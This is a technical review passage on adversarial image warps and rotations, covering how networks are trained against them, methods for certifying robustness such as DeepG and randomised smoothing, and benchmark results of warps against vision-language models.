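Training only on the attack with the highest loss can leave the other attacks with no influence. Sun and colleagues found that the stronger they made the noise, the more their jointly trained network resembled one trained on noise alone, because noise nearly always had the highest loss. Weighting the losses equally is not much safer, since a large loss still dominates the average.

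Their alternative, Pareto adversarial training, adjusts the weights as training proceeds. It takes its name from Pareto optimality, the state in which nothing can improve without something else getting worse. There are four losses, for unaltered images, noise, flow fields, and affine changes (rotating, shifting and stretching the whole picture). For each batch, the method chooses non-negative weights α that sum to one and minimise

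the sum, over all pairs i and j, of the average of (αᵢLᵢ − αⱼLⱼ)².

This makes the weighted losses as equal as possible. If the losses are steady at 1 for unaltered images, 2 for flow, 4 for noise and 4 for affine changes, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and each weighted loss is 1/2. If an attack becomes too strong, its weight falls automatically. Another condition fixes the total of the three weighted attack losses at a chosen value r. Raising r shifts weight from the unaltered images to the attacked ones.

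Training against warps and pixel noise together gains little when the noise is at the usual strength. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over several attack strengths, counting only images that the network classifies correctly before the attack.

| Training | Noise | Flow | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.8% | 9.3% | 57.3% |
| Noise only | 70.2% | 72.3% | 18.9% |
| Flow and affine | 12.1% | 83.6% | 41.0% |
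| All, highest loss | 52.0% | 85.3% | 40.1% |
| All, average loss | 49.7% | 79.9% | 65.0% |
| All, Pareto | 51.7% | 80.4% | 66.4% |

The Pareto network beats plain averaging by about 1.3 points per attack. Under noise, it still scores 18.6 points below the network trained only on noise. Flow fields may not be the cause, because the training also included affine changes, which are known to conflict with noise.

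Pareto training's advantage over averaging is much larger when training uses noise of 16/255. Averaging produced a network with 56.4% clean accuracy, while Pareto training with r = 3.7 kept 79.7%. The published scores understate this gap because they exclude images that the network misclassified before any attack. When multiplied by clean accuracy, the scores for averaging are 36% under noise, 46% under flow and 29% under affine changes, compared with 47%, 62% and 54% for Pareto training.

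Sun and colleagues conclude that their method balances the different kinds of robustness "perfectly", but their experiments can't establish that. They trained Pareto networks at several values of r, and the choice matters, since clean accuracy fell from 82.6% at r = 3.5 to 61.5% at r = 4.2. They tested averaging only with equal weights. Searching over other fixed weights might have narrowed the gap between averaging and the Pareto method, particularly where the noise was too strong.

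### Budgets, attack strength or data?

Three of these studies used CIFAR-10, so differences between datasets cannot explain why they disagree, but their warps differed a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues say they used the original stAdv limits on CIFAR-10. Later work gives that limit as 0.05, although in Xiao and colleagues' paper 0.05 is the weight of the smoothness penalty. If the limit is in units of the usual sampling grid, whose coordinates run from −1 to 1, it allows displacements of up to 0.8 pixels.

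| Study | Largest displacement | Steps in the warp test | Noise-trained, under warps | Warp-trained, under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | about 0.8 pixels | 200 | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| Zhang and Wang | 0.3 pixels | 20 | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | about 0.24 pixels | 3 to 15 | 72.3% | 12.1% |

Noise training helps more against smaller warps. The tests with smaller warps also used fewer attack steps, so the table alone doesn't show which of the two explains the difference. But 20 steps cut the accuracy of Zhang and Wang's undefended network to 0.1%, and the same attack did more damage to a noise-trained network as they raised the displacement limit towards one pixel. Warp size is therefore probably the main reason for the difference in that column.

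This fits the earlier point that small warps act much like bounded noise. Warp training reduces sensitivity only to the patterns of pixel changes that warps can make, so it should help less against noise than noise training helps against warps, as it did in all three studies. On MNIST, where Sun and colleagues allowed displacements of up to 2.8 pixels, training on flow and affine changes even lowered accuracy under noise, from 29.4% for a standard network to 0.2%.

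The loss from joint training also seems to grow with the elastic budget. A budget of 2 pixels on a 224-pixel photograph and one of 0.3 pixels on CIFAR-10 are both roughly 1% of the image width. At that size, joint training lowered elastic UAR by 5 points in one study and accuracy under warps by 10.6 points in the other, using the several-step rows. UAR fell by 16 points at 1.8% of the width and by 48 points at 3.6%, while the accuracy of Laidlaw and colleagues' best mixed network fell by 14 points at about 2.5%. The match is only rough, because UAR and accuracy are different scales and the noise limits varied. Still, most of the disagreement disappears when one compares warps of similar size and leaves out the one-step results, whose test was too weak.

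### Adding warps to a trained network

Joint training requires the defender to know every attack in advance. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) considers a network that is already in use when somebody publishes a new attack such as stAdv. Retraining from scratch on all the attacks is slow, so the defender fine-tunes the network for 10 passes over the data, compared with 100 in the initial training. But fine-tuning on stAdv alone makes the network lose some of its resistance to L2 noise.

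The remedy is a penalty on the largest distance an attack can move the network's scores:

R = average over images x of max over x′ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂,

where h(x) is the list of scores for all labels and x′ ranges over the attacked versions of x. A theorem motivates it. If moving the scores by one unit changes the loss by at most M, an attack that moves them by at most a changes the loss by at most M·a. The losses under two attacks that move the scores by at most a and b therefore differ by at most M·(a + b), apart from a sampling error that shrinks with more data. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds when the warp is still unknown, because training then controls a but not b.

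For a sequence of attacks that included L2 noise, stAdv and recolouring, the penalty raised the share of images classified correctly under every attack by 5.48 percentage points over the same procedure without it. In separate fine-tuning tests, the gain reached 7.85 points. The penalty based on random noise, which takes less compute, had helped against stAdv in initial training but was not enough to preserve earlier robustness during fine-tuning.

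*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) argues that one set of weights should not have to handle such different attacks. Its analysis concerns colour changes, but the same reasoning can be applied to warps. To tell two classes apart, a network's output must change by some amount C when the image moves by a vector u in pixel space. The smallest gradient that achieves this has length C/‖u‖. If the network must also ignore a family of changes, only the part of u outside that family is useful. For example, if u = (3, 4) and the network must ignore changes along the first axis, the usable length drops from 5 to 4. The gradient must then be 25% longer, which makes the network 25% more sensitive to L2 noise.

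With a free flow field, a small displacement can brighten or darken any pixel in a greyscale picture where there is a brightness gradient. By this argument, a network completely insensitive to such warps would have to ignore every edge and look only at flat areas, which would make most objects unrecognisable. Training can therefore aim only at partial insensitivity. A network insensitive to smoothed warps would have to ignore far fewer patterns, so training against these warps and noise together should be easier.

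TaFD groups attacks by the spatial frequencies they disturb. Noise is concentrated in fine detail, colour changes are concentrated in broad areas, and stAdv forms a cluster separate from the other four attacks examined. A small classifier predicts which group of attacks a picture belongs to and sends it to filters trained for that group. On CIFAR-100, this gave 13.6% accuracy under L∞ noise and 37.4% under a colour attack, compared with 25.5% and 2.9% for an earlier joint method and 4.7% and 30.3% for another. TaFD's accuracy is better balanced across the two attacks, but under noise it is still only about half of what noise training alone achieves. Choosing one set of filters per picture also gives attackers a reason to mix the groups, as Zhang and Wang did when they put a warp and noise into the same image and cut their noise-trained network's accuracy from about 45% to 12%.

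## Certificates that no small warp changes the label

Robust accuracy measured by an attack can only overestimate robustness, because a better search might succeed where the attack failed, as AutoAttack did against DINOv2. Ruoss, Baader and colleagues point out in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2020) that later attacks broke many networks that had withstood earlier ones. A *certificate* is a proof that the label stays the same for every image in the perturbation set. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate.

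### Between the grid points

If the perturbation set is finite, testing every image in it proves whether any of them changes the label. This works for shifts by whole pixels, but rotation angles vary continuously. Engstrom and colleagues' grid tests angles two degrees apart, so an attacker can choose an angle a full degree from the nearest tested one. A one-degree rotation moves the content at the midpoint of a CIFAR-10 image's side by 0.28 pixels, which can change a pixel's value at a sharp edge by several times the usual noise limit.

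A finer grid leaves smaller gaps between the tested transformations, but failures can still occur in those gaps. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml used a grid of 7,500 transformations and found failures that the usual 775 had missed, and a grid of 75,000 might reveal more. Ruling out failures in the gaps requires a proven limit on how much can change between one tested point and the next.

### Intervals for two pixels at an edge

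One kind of certificate bounds the value of every pixel over the whole range of transformations and passes the bounds through the network. In the earlier example, an edge has a dark pixel (0.1) on the left and a bright one (0.9) on the right. If the attacker can move the reading point by t, from a quarter of a pixel left (t = −0.25) to a quarter right (t = 0.25), the dark pixel can take any value from 0.1 to 0.3 and the bright one any value from 0.7 to 0.9.

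A program called a verifier carries such intervals from layer to layer. If a layer subtracts the dark pixel from the bright one, the result lies between 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. At the output, the verifier compares the lowest possible score of the correct label with the highest possible score of every other label. If the correct label's score is still higher, no transformation in the range can change the predicted label.

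Suppose the network answers correctly whenever the difference exceeds 0.5. The proof fails because the intervals allow a difference of 0.4. But that would require the dark pixel to take its value from its right while the bright pixel takes its value from its left, and a single shift moves both in the same direction. The smallest difference a shift can actually produce is 0.6, so the network answers correctly even though the proof fails.

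*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) preserves this link by bounding each pixel with straight lines in t instead of fixed numbers. Here the dark pixel is at most 0.2 + 0.4t and the bright one is at least 0.8 + 0.4t. When the verifier subtracts the first bound from the second, t cancels, leaving a difference of at least 0.6, which is enough.

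### How DeepG fits its lines

When a picture turns, a pixel's value follows a curve that can bend sharply each time the reading point enters a new square of the original image. DeepG, the system that Balunović and colleagues built, finds a safe lower line in three steps:

1. It samples some angles and finds the line that stays below the curve at those angles with the smallest average gap.
2. It bounds how far that line might rise above the curve at angles it did not sample.
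3. It lowers the line by that amount.

In one example, a pixel in an MNIST digit has values of 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. The best line below these points is 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle. DeepG proves that this line exceeds the curve by at most 0.10 anywhere between 0 and π/4, so the lowered line 0.97 − 0.90φ stays at or below the curve over that whole range.

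The second step uses a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast a quantity can change. Suppose the gap between line and curve changes by at most 2 per radian. If DeepG divides the range of angles into slices 0.01 radians wide and checks the middle of each, every angle is within 0.005 radians of a checked one, so the gaps at the two angles differ by at most 0.01. DeepG keeps splitting the slices with the worst possible gap until the bound is tight enough.

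On CIFAR-10, DeepG certified 87.8% of correctly classified images for rotations of up to 10° in either direction. When misclassified images are included, certified accuracy is 62.5%, against a clean accuracy of 71.2%. On MNIST, DeepG certified 87.8% of correctly classified digits for rotations of up to 30° and 77.0% for shifts of up to two pixels each way. Plain intervals certified 28.4%, 7.1% and 0% on the same three tests. Larger networks take much longer to verify. For one with 312,000 neurons, checking rotations of just 2° took an average of 528 seconds per CIFAR-10 image.

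Neither a failed proof nor a failed attack shows whether a harmful warp exists. For an MNIST network trained with random shifts, 100 random guesses fooled the network on 4.0% of digits, and DeepG certified 46.5%. For the other half, nobody knows whether a harmful shift exists. Training on both PGD noise and random shifts raised the certified share to 77.0%, though noise training alone gave only 20.2%. Balunović and colleagues explain that the verifier treats a range of possible pixel values like noise, so a network that is insensitive to noise gets tighter bounds. Noise training can therefore make spatial robustness easier to prove, although noise training alone made MNIST networks much worse under grid search.

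### Smooth flow fields

In a flow field, each pixel has its own displacement vector, so there is no shared parameter to cancel. Ruoss and colleagues limit the horizontal and vertical components of each vector to δ pixels, and the difference between neighbouring vectors to γ. stAdv penalises this difference but sets no hard limit on it.

At the same edge, let the dark pixel move by v and the bright one by w. The two lines now give a difference of at least 0.6 + 0.4(w − v). With no smoothness limit, w − v can be as low as −0.5, and the bound falls back to 0.4. With γ = 0.1, w − v is at least −0.1, so the bound is 0.56 and the proof succeeds. Real networks combine thousands of pixels, so Ruoss and colleagues give the lines and the smoothness limits to a linear-programming solver.

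The table shows the share of images certified by a slow solver that represents the network exactly, with a limit of five minutes per image. Both networks had been trained to resist noise.

| Network | δ | No smoothness limit | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 0.3 | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| MNIST, small | 0.5 | 76% | 85% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 0.3 | 56% | 60% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 0.5 | 34% | 42% | 48% |

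Smoothness matters far more with a faster but looser verifier, where it raised the certified share on the MNIST network at δ = 0.4 from 6% to 77%. The strictest setting, γ = 0.001, is less impressive than it looks because the arrows along a 28-pixel row can differ by at most 0.027 pixels, so the attacker can do little more than slide the whole digit by a fraction of a pixel.

On a CIFAR-10 network with 108,000 neurons, the exact solver certified 89% of images at δ = 0.4 and γ = 0.1, taking about 19 minutes per image. Networks with this kind of training rarely reach 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so that percentage probably excludes misclassified images, as DeepG's does.

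These displacements are small compared with those used in attacks. ADef needed displacements of more than a pixel on average to fool ordinary MNIST networks. At δ = 0.9 without a smoothness limit, Ruoss and colleagues could certify only 5% of digits on another small network. A 2° rotation moves the middle of an MNIST border by nearly half a pixel, so Ruoss and colleagues recommend specialised methods such as DeepG for rotations.

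### Seconds instead of minutes

The main advance of 2026 is faster certification. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) prove that DeepG's best line always touches at least one sampled point. Their program, Super-DeepG, therefore tries each point in turn and computes the best slope from a formula, without a solver. It also checks a fixed set of slices at once, so a graphics processor can handle every pixel in parallel.

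| Rotation | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | DeepG, per image | Super-DeepG, per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | 98% | 98% | 211 s | 0.4 s |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 74% | 65% | 2,390 s | 1.9 s |

Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. A faster program can cut the range into smaller pieces and certify each separately. On MNIST, Cohen and colleagues certified 86% of digits with 6° pieces and 98% with 1° pieces, and that 98% included every digit the network classified correctly. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) had instead tightened the bounds by joining several lines for each pixel. This certified 91% of digits with 6° pieces, a smaller gain than Cohen and colleagues got from using 1° pieces.

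Another approach is to train the network to be easier to verify. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built a verifier fast enough to run during training. Cohen and colleagues found that it certifies 63.2% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10° on a network with 80.5% clean accuracy. But the verifier's bounds are loose. On a network that had not been trained for it, it certified at most 23%, while Super-DeepG certified 65%.

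Neither approach works well on harder images. On TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5°. Yang, Laurel and colleagues' specially trained network had 13% certified accuracy and only 26% clean accuracy.

### Randomised smoothing

Bounds tend to loosen with every layer they pass through, which is why most of these networks are small. *Randomised smoothing* never looks inside the network. It builds a new classifier g that averages the old one's answers over random transformations:

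g(x) = the label y with the highest average of p(y | T(x, ε)) over random ε.

Here p(y | ·) is the probability that the original network assigns to label y, T is the transformation, and ε is its random parameter, for example a shift drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The proof covers g, so getting the guarantee requires running the network many times for each prediction. Engstrom and colleagues' vote over random copies works similarly but has no proof.

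Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, start with transformations whose parameters add:

T(T(x, α), β) = T(x, α + β).

If an attacker shifts the picture by α, g averages over α + ε instead of ε. This is the same bell curve with its centre moved by α. When α is small compared with σ, the two curves overlap so much that the averages cannot differ greatly. If the winning label averages at least p_A and every other label at most p_B, g keeps its answer as long as

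|α| < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, it gives 2.33 and −2.33, so the certificate covers shifts of up to 2.33σ.

The averages come from sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which Li and colleagues set at 0.1%. Even if all 100,000 random copies get the same label, sampling can only show at this confidence that p_A exceeds about 0.99993, which limits the certified range to about 3.8σ. This limit explains an abrupt jump in their ImageNet results for shifts of up to 100 pixels. Certified accuracy was 0% with σ = 20, where the limit is about 76 pixels, and 50% with σ = 30, where it is about 114 pixels.

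A shift of 100 pixels is far more than the 24 that grid attacks use on ImageNet, but the result relies on the addition rule. That rule holds exactly for circular shifts, but Li and colleagues describe filling the gap with a mirror image and treat these shifts as additive too. If a row of pixels 1, 2, 3 moves one place to the right, the 3 leaves the frame, and moving the row back cannot restore it. The rule therefore seems only approximate for mirrored shifts, and testing every whole-pixel shift would be a safer proof.

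### Why rotation is harder

Rotating a picture by 15° twice does not give the same picture as rotating it once by 30°, because interpolation blurs the picture a little each time. If the attacker submits a rotated picture and g rotates it again at random, g averages over pictures that have been interpolated twice. The bell-curve argument no longer applies, because it compares pictures that have each been interpolated once.

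For rotations, Li and colleagues therefore smooth with random pixel noise, for which addition is exact. The formula above then gives an L2 radius R, and no pixel change smaller than R can alter the label. They rotate the picture to N closely spaced angles and compute R at each. If every picture at an angle in between is within the smallest of these radii of one of the N pictures, no rotation in the range changes the label.

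The distance that R must exceed is the interpolation error

M = max over angles α of min over i of ‖T(x, α) − T(x, αᵢ)‖₂,

where α₁ to α_N are the chosen angles. To bound M, the program places a second set of n angles in each gap and measures only the distances between pictures, without running the network. A Lipschitz constant covers what remains between these finer angles. With N = 556 and n = 200, this takes less than two seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. A single fine grid would require running the smoothed classifier, with up to 10,000 noisy copies each time, at about 111,000 angles instead of 556.

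Rotating a square picture also cuts off its corners abruptly, so Li and colleagues black out everything outside the largest centred circle, which removes about a fifth of the picture. The table compares their certified accuracy with accuracy under the stronger of two adaptive attacks.

| Rotation | Certified | Smoothed network, attacked | Undefended network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50° | 97.4% | 98.2% | 11.0% |
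| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 70.6% | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | 63.6% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |

On ImageNet, smoothing lowered clean accuracy to 46.2%, from 74.4% for the undefended network, and under attack the smoothed network was less than one percentage point more accurate than the undefended one. Halving the noise level raised clean accuracy to 55.6% but cut certified accuracy to 9.8%, and doubling it lowered both. Certification usually takes under 200 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and between 200 and 2,000 seconds for an ImageNet image.

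### Smoothing the coordinates

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) avoids the interpolation error by adding the random numbers, ε, to the coordinates. If p is the list of pixel positions, the classifier averages over copies of the image sampled at p + ε. An attacker who adds a flow field ψ changes this to p + ψ + ε. The addition is exact because interpolation happens only once, at the end.

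This makes rotations much easier to certify. Alfarra and colleagues report certified accuracies of 91.8% on CIFAR-10 and 39.0% on ImageNet for rotations of up to 10°. But the guarantee assumes that the classifier can still read from the original image. An attacker who uploads a rotated file has already interpolated it, and the classifier's random movements interpolate it again. The certificate does not bound the resulting error. Alfarra and colleagues caution that their threat model differs from those of DeepG and TSS, so their higher figures do not mean that the method protects better against stored images.

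The same method can certify free flow fields, but only tiny ones, because the limit applies to the combined length of all the arrows. At a limit of 2 pixels, certified accuracy is 90% on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10. When a whole CIFAR-10 picture shifts, all 1,024 arrows count toward that limit, so each can be only a sixteenth of a pixel long. Alfarra and colleagues certify larger warps by restricting them to families with few parameters, such as smooth ripples described by eight numbers.

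They also certify rotations of up to 10° combined with size changes of up to 20% and shifts of about 4 pixels on MNIST or 5 on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is 79.8% on MNIST and 50.4% on CIFAR-10. Of these methods, this comes closest to covering a full rotation-translation attack, though only under the weaker threat model.

### Certified and attacked ranges

| Transformation | Usual range in attacks | Certificate |
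|---|---|---|
| Rotation, MNIST | ±30° | 98% at ±30° (Super-DeepG) |
| Rotation, CIFAR-10 | ±30° | 63.6% at ±30° (TSS) |
| Rotation, ImageNet | ±30° | 30.4% at ±30° (TSS) |
| Free flow field, MNIST | up to 3 pixels | 76% at 0.5 pixels (Ruoss and colleagues) |

Certifying digits against rotation alone is thus nearly solved. Adding shifts multiplies the number of pieces to check. Covering 30° and 3 pixels in either direction with pieces of 1° and 0.2 pixels takes 60 × 30 × 30 = 54,000 pieces per image. Super-DeepG certified MNIST shifts of up to one pixel, a range of 100 such pieces, in 1.34 seconds. At that rate the full attack range would take about 12 minutes per digit, if pieces that combine rotation with both shifts are no slower to certify and their bounds are no looser. This approach looks much less promising for photographs, because the networks are larger and the bounds are already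 loose.

Real cameras also move in three dimensions, which stretches one side of a flat object in the image and shrinks the other. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the line-fitting method to these changes of perspective for flat scenes such as road signs and runways. On an MNIST network, the method certified 76% of digits when the camera turned sideways by up to 1°, 25% at 5° and none at 10°. It certified no images on networks that classify traffic signs, although many of those runs hit the time limit. On a classifier that shows pilots whether a runway is visible, it certified 16% of images for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1°.

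Durand and colleagues read these results as signs of real weakness in the networks. They may be right, but the runway classifier had no robustness training, and failing to certify an image doesn't prove that a warp can change its label. The zero at 10° also comes from bounding the entire range at once. Splitting the range into smaller pieces, as Super-DeepG does, might certify many of those digits.

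## Warps against vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and text, such as a photograph and a question about it, and answers in text. Most of these models contain a vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, which turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers as input to a language model. The encoder is often a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. If a warp causes errors in the encoder's output, the language model receives faulty information about the image, though it can sometimes produce the right answer from the question alone.

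Two studies from March 2026 tested vision-language models with warps. One applied random warps, which imitate ordinary damage, and the other searched for harmful ones, as an attacker would.

### Random warps in VLM-RobustBench

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested eleven open models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on 49 kinds of image change. Forty-two of the changes come in three strengths, and the other seven, such as flips, are either on or off. The main results cover nine models: three versions of Qwen3-VL, three of InternVL3.5, two of Molmo2, and Gemma 3 12B. The other two are Qwen3-VL models that reason at length before answering.

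The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which are mostly about what a picture shows, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which test professional-level knowledge. Removing the picture lowered accuracy by 46.7 percentage points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so MMBench is the better test of vision. The table gives the average drop in MMBench accuracy, in percentage points, for two of the model families.

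| Change | Qwen3-VL, weak | medium | strong | InternVL3.5, weak | medium | strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic warp | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile", and that mild spatial changes often do more harm than visually severe noise or compression. This is clearly right for compression, but for noise it depends on the model and the warp. A weak elastic warp lowers the score by less than a point. A medium one does slightly more harm than the strongest shot noise (the grain of a photograph taken in poor light) on Qwen3-VL, but much less harm than that noise on InternVL3.5.

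The claim about mild changes rests mainly on glass blur, which swaps nearby pixels at random and blurs the result. The swapping is roughly a random flow field with no smoothness. Glass blur does less harm as its strength rises. In the paper's list of settings, only the blur gets wider, so the stronger versions may smooth over the jagged edges that the swapping leaves.

Upsampling, which enlarges the picture by up to six times, caused the largest loss on MMBench for every model, between 26 and 34 points. Enlarging a picture discards nothing, so losses this big probably depend on a later step, such as the program cropping the result or the model shrinking an oversized input. Counting them as evidence about warps would be risky.

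Saxena and colleagues gave each picture one random warp, the same for every model, and did not search for a more damaging one, so none of these figures is an attack result. Optimised elastic warps lowered the accuracy of image classifiers far more than random ones did, so an attacker could probably lower accuracy further here too. But the strong elastic warps may also be an unfair test. They removed 54% of the accuracy that the picture had contributed on MMBench, and Saxena and colleagues did not check whether people could still answer the questions. They also give the warp's strength as a scale factor, not in pixels, so it cannot be compared with the budgets used against classifiers.

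Rotation did less harm than elastic warps. Rotating the picture by up to 30° was not among the five most harmful changes for any model on MMBench, so it lowered Qwen3-VL-30B's score by no more than 5.7 points. A vertical flip lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, and a horizontal flip by 6.9. Part of the loss from the horizontal flip may not reflect model error, because the flip reverses the right answer to any question about left and right.

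Longer reasoning did not make up for distorted images. On MMBench, the two reasoning models lost about 30 points under the strongest upsampling, as did the ordinary models. On MMMU-Pro, their worst losses were 19 and 23 points, compared with 7 and 9 for the ordinary models of the same size. The reasoning models had started 12 to 15 points higher, which left more room for their scores to fall.

### Do patches explain the weakness?

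Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause is the division of images into patches. An encoder learns what typical patches look like. A warp or a glass blur rearranges the content inside each patch, so the patch may no longer resemble anything from training, while darkening or compressing an image leaves everything in its place. They do not test this hypothesis. A direct test would apply the same warps to models that differ only in patch size or in whether they use patches.

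Other work shows that the patch grid does affect how models process images. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) showed encoders a coloured grid and measured how well each cell's colour could be recovered from the encoder's output. Cells inside a single patch were easier to recover than cells split by a patch border. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) asked models to count the cells in such grids, and accuracy fell at regular intervals of cell size, whenever the cell borders lined up with the patches.

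The closest thing to a controlled test concerns resizing. Many recent models divide a picture according to its size, so one extra row of pixels can change the number of tiles or patches. Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, compared pairs of images that differed by one pixel in height or width. In seven open models, answers switched between correct and wrong 5.6 percentage points more often when the difference also changed the division. In four of these models, they also tested the two changes separately. Changing only the division altered the correctness of more answers than changing only the image, by 3.6 to 7.9 percentage points.

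Lin and colleagues examined 300 errors caused by a change in how the picture was divided. In 59% of them, the model could still read out the correct text when told what to look for, so the information had often survived. In one model, they also blocked the language model's access to the relevant part of the picture. After they subtracted the effect of blocking other areas, this changed 82% of the answers under the division that had worked but only 38% under the one that had failed, so the model apparently relied less on the right area when it failed.

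These experiments make the hypothesis more believable, but none of them involves warping images, and two facts count against patches as the whole explanation. First, elastic warps also fool convolutional networks, which have no such patches. Second, *Constructive Distortion* (2025) improves a model's answers by stretching the parts of a picture that matter for the question and squeezing the rest. This moves content across patch borders nearly everywhere, so crossing a border cannot be harmful in itself. Warps may plausibly still do harm by scrambling fine detail within patches, which would fit the results for glass blur.

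### Wrinkles found by a search

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, treat a picture as if it were printed on cloth. They build a height map of an imaginary surface by adding up ripples, each of which spreads from a random centre and fades with distance. The ripples come in three sizes, for broad bends, folds and fine creases. The slope of the surface then gives the flow field:

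f(p) = γ · ∇z(p),

where z is the height and γ sets how far the content moves, with separate values for the two directions. Content on the crest of a wrinkle stays put because the surface is level there, while content on the flanks moves. Bilinear interpolation produces the warped picture, and a last step changes the brightness to follow the height.

The attacker controls only a few numbers, such as the strength and spacing of the ripples. A genetic algorithm chooses them by trying a small group of settings, keeping the best, recombining and randomly altering them, and repeating this for up to 350 tries per picture. The algorithm needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. Until the label changes, it mainly favors settings that lower the model's confidence in the correct label. After that, it favors settings that keep the picture as close as possible to the original.

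The direct targets were four CLIP models, which classify a picture by choosing the category name that matches it best. The test used 300 photographs of everyday objects in 30 categories. The table shows how many photographs each model still classified correctly.

| Attack | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| Natural light | 94% | 97% | 97% | 93% |
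| Shadow | 84% | 82% | 95% | 79% |
| Illumination (ITA) | 46% | 64% | 84% | 51% |
| Wrinkles, random | 52% | 68% | 75% | 53% |
| Wrinkles, searched | 43% | 58% | 66% | 42% |

The searched wrinkles succeeded on roughly 33% to 56% of the pictures each model had classified correctly. Flow-field attacks on undefended classifiers succeeded far more often, nearly every time, but they used gradients and could move every pixel separately.

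Random wrinkles cause most of the damage. The search adds only 9 to 11 points, a small gain from up to 350 tries. Perhaps most pictures that survive one random wrinkle survive hundreds of them, much as some CIFAR-10 images resist almost every rotation. Or the "random" row may already involve some selection. Either way, the damage added by the attacker's search is much closer to 10 points than to the 54 that the paper reports for OpenCLIP.

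A bigger problem with the comparison is that all three baseline attacks change the lighting and none moves pixels. The wrinkle attack changes the lighting too. At the middle of its allowed settings, every pixel loses between 10% and 40% of its brightness. On OpenCLIP, the illumination attack came within three points of the wrinkle attack without any warp. Hu and colleagues did not test wrinkles with the brightness step switched off, so it is unknown how much of the damage the movement causes. They tested the ripple sizes separately, and the fine creases generally did more harm alone than the broad bends or the folds. This resembles the flow-field attacks on classifiers, which also worked more by disturbing small regions than by bending objects.

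Hu and colleagues then showed the same wrinkled pictures to six models that write text: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, OpenFlamingo, two versions of BLIP-2, and InstructBLIP. All have between 3 and 7 billion parameters and date from 2023 or early 2024. GPT-4 graded the answers. The share of correct answers to questions about the pictures fell by 23 to 31 points, for example from 68% to 45% on LLaVA-1.5, while the illumination attack lowered it by 20 to 26. Caption scores fell by 17 to 40 points. This is an easy transfer test, because Hu and colleagues had made each wrinkled picture on a CLIP model of the same type as the target's encoder. Random wrinkles again accounted for most of the drop. They lowered LLaVA-1.5's caption score from 78.6 to 56.6, and searched wrinkles lowered it to 54.5.

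No people took part in the evaluation. GPT-4o rated how natural the pictures looked, giving the originals 3.65 and the searched wrinkles between 2.29 and 2.72. The wrinkles scored higher than the lighting attacks on three of the four models, but on OpenCLIP the natural light attack scored slightly higher, at 2.32 against 2.29. Because these ratings don't measure whether people can still recognise the objects, some of the successful attacks may be pictures that would confuse a person too.

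### Creased paper and newer models

The best evidence on stronger models comes from photographs of physically warped pages. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Real5-OmniDocBench*, printed 1,355 document pages, then folded, rolled, crumpled or curved them and photographed them with phones. They inspected the photographs and retook any that were illegible, a human check that the two March studies lack. The models had to reproduce each page's text, tables and formulas, and were scored out of 100.

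| Model | Scanned | Warped paper | Tilted camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4 | 76.3 | 75.0 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 89.5 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 89.4 | 90.0 | 86.6 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 92.1 | 86.0 | 77.5 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 93.4 | 91.3 | 91.7 |

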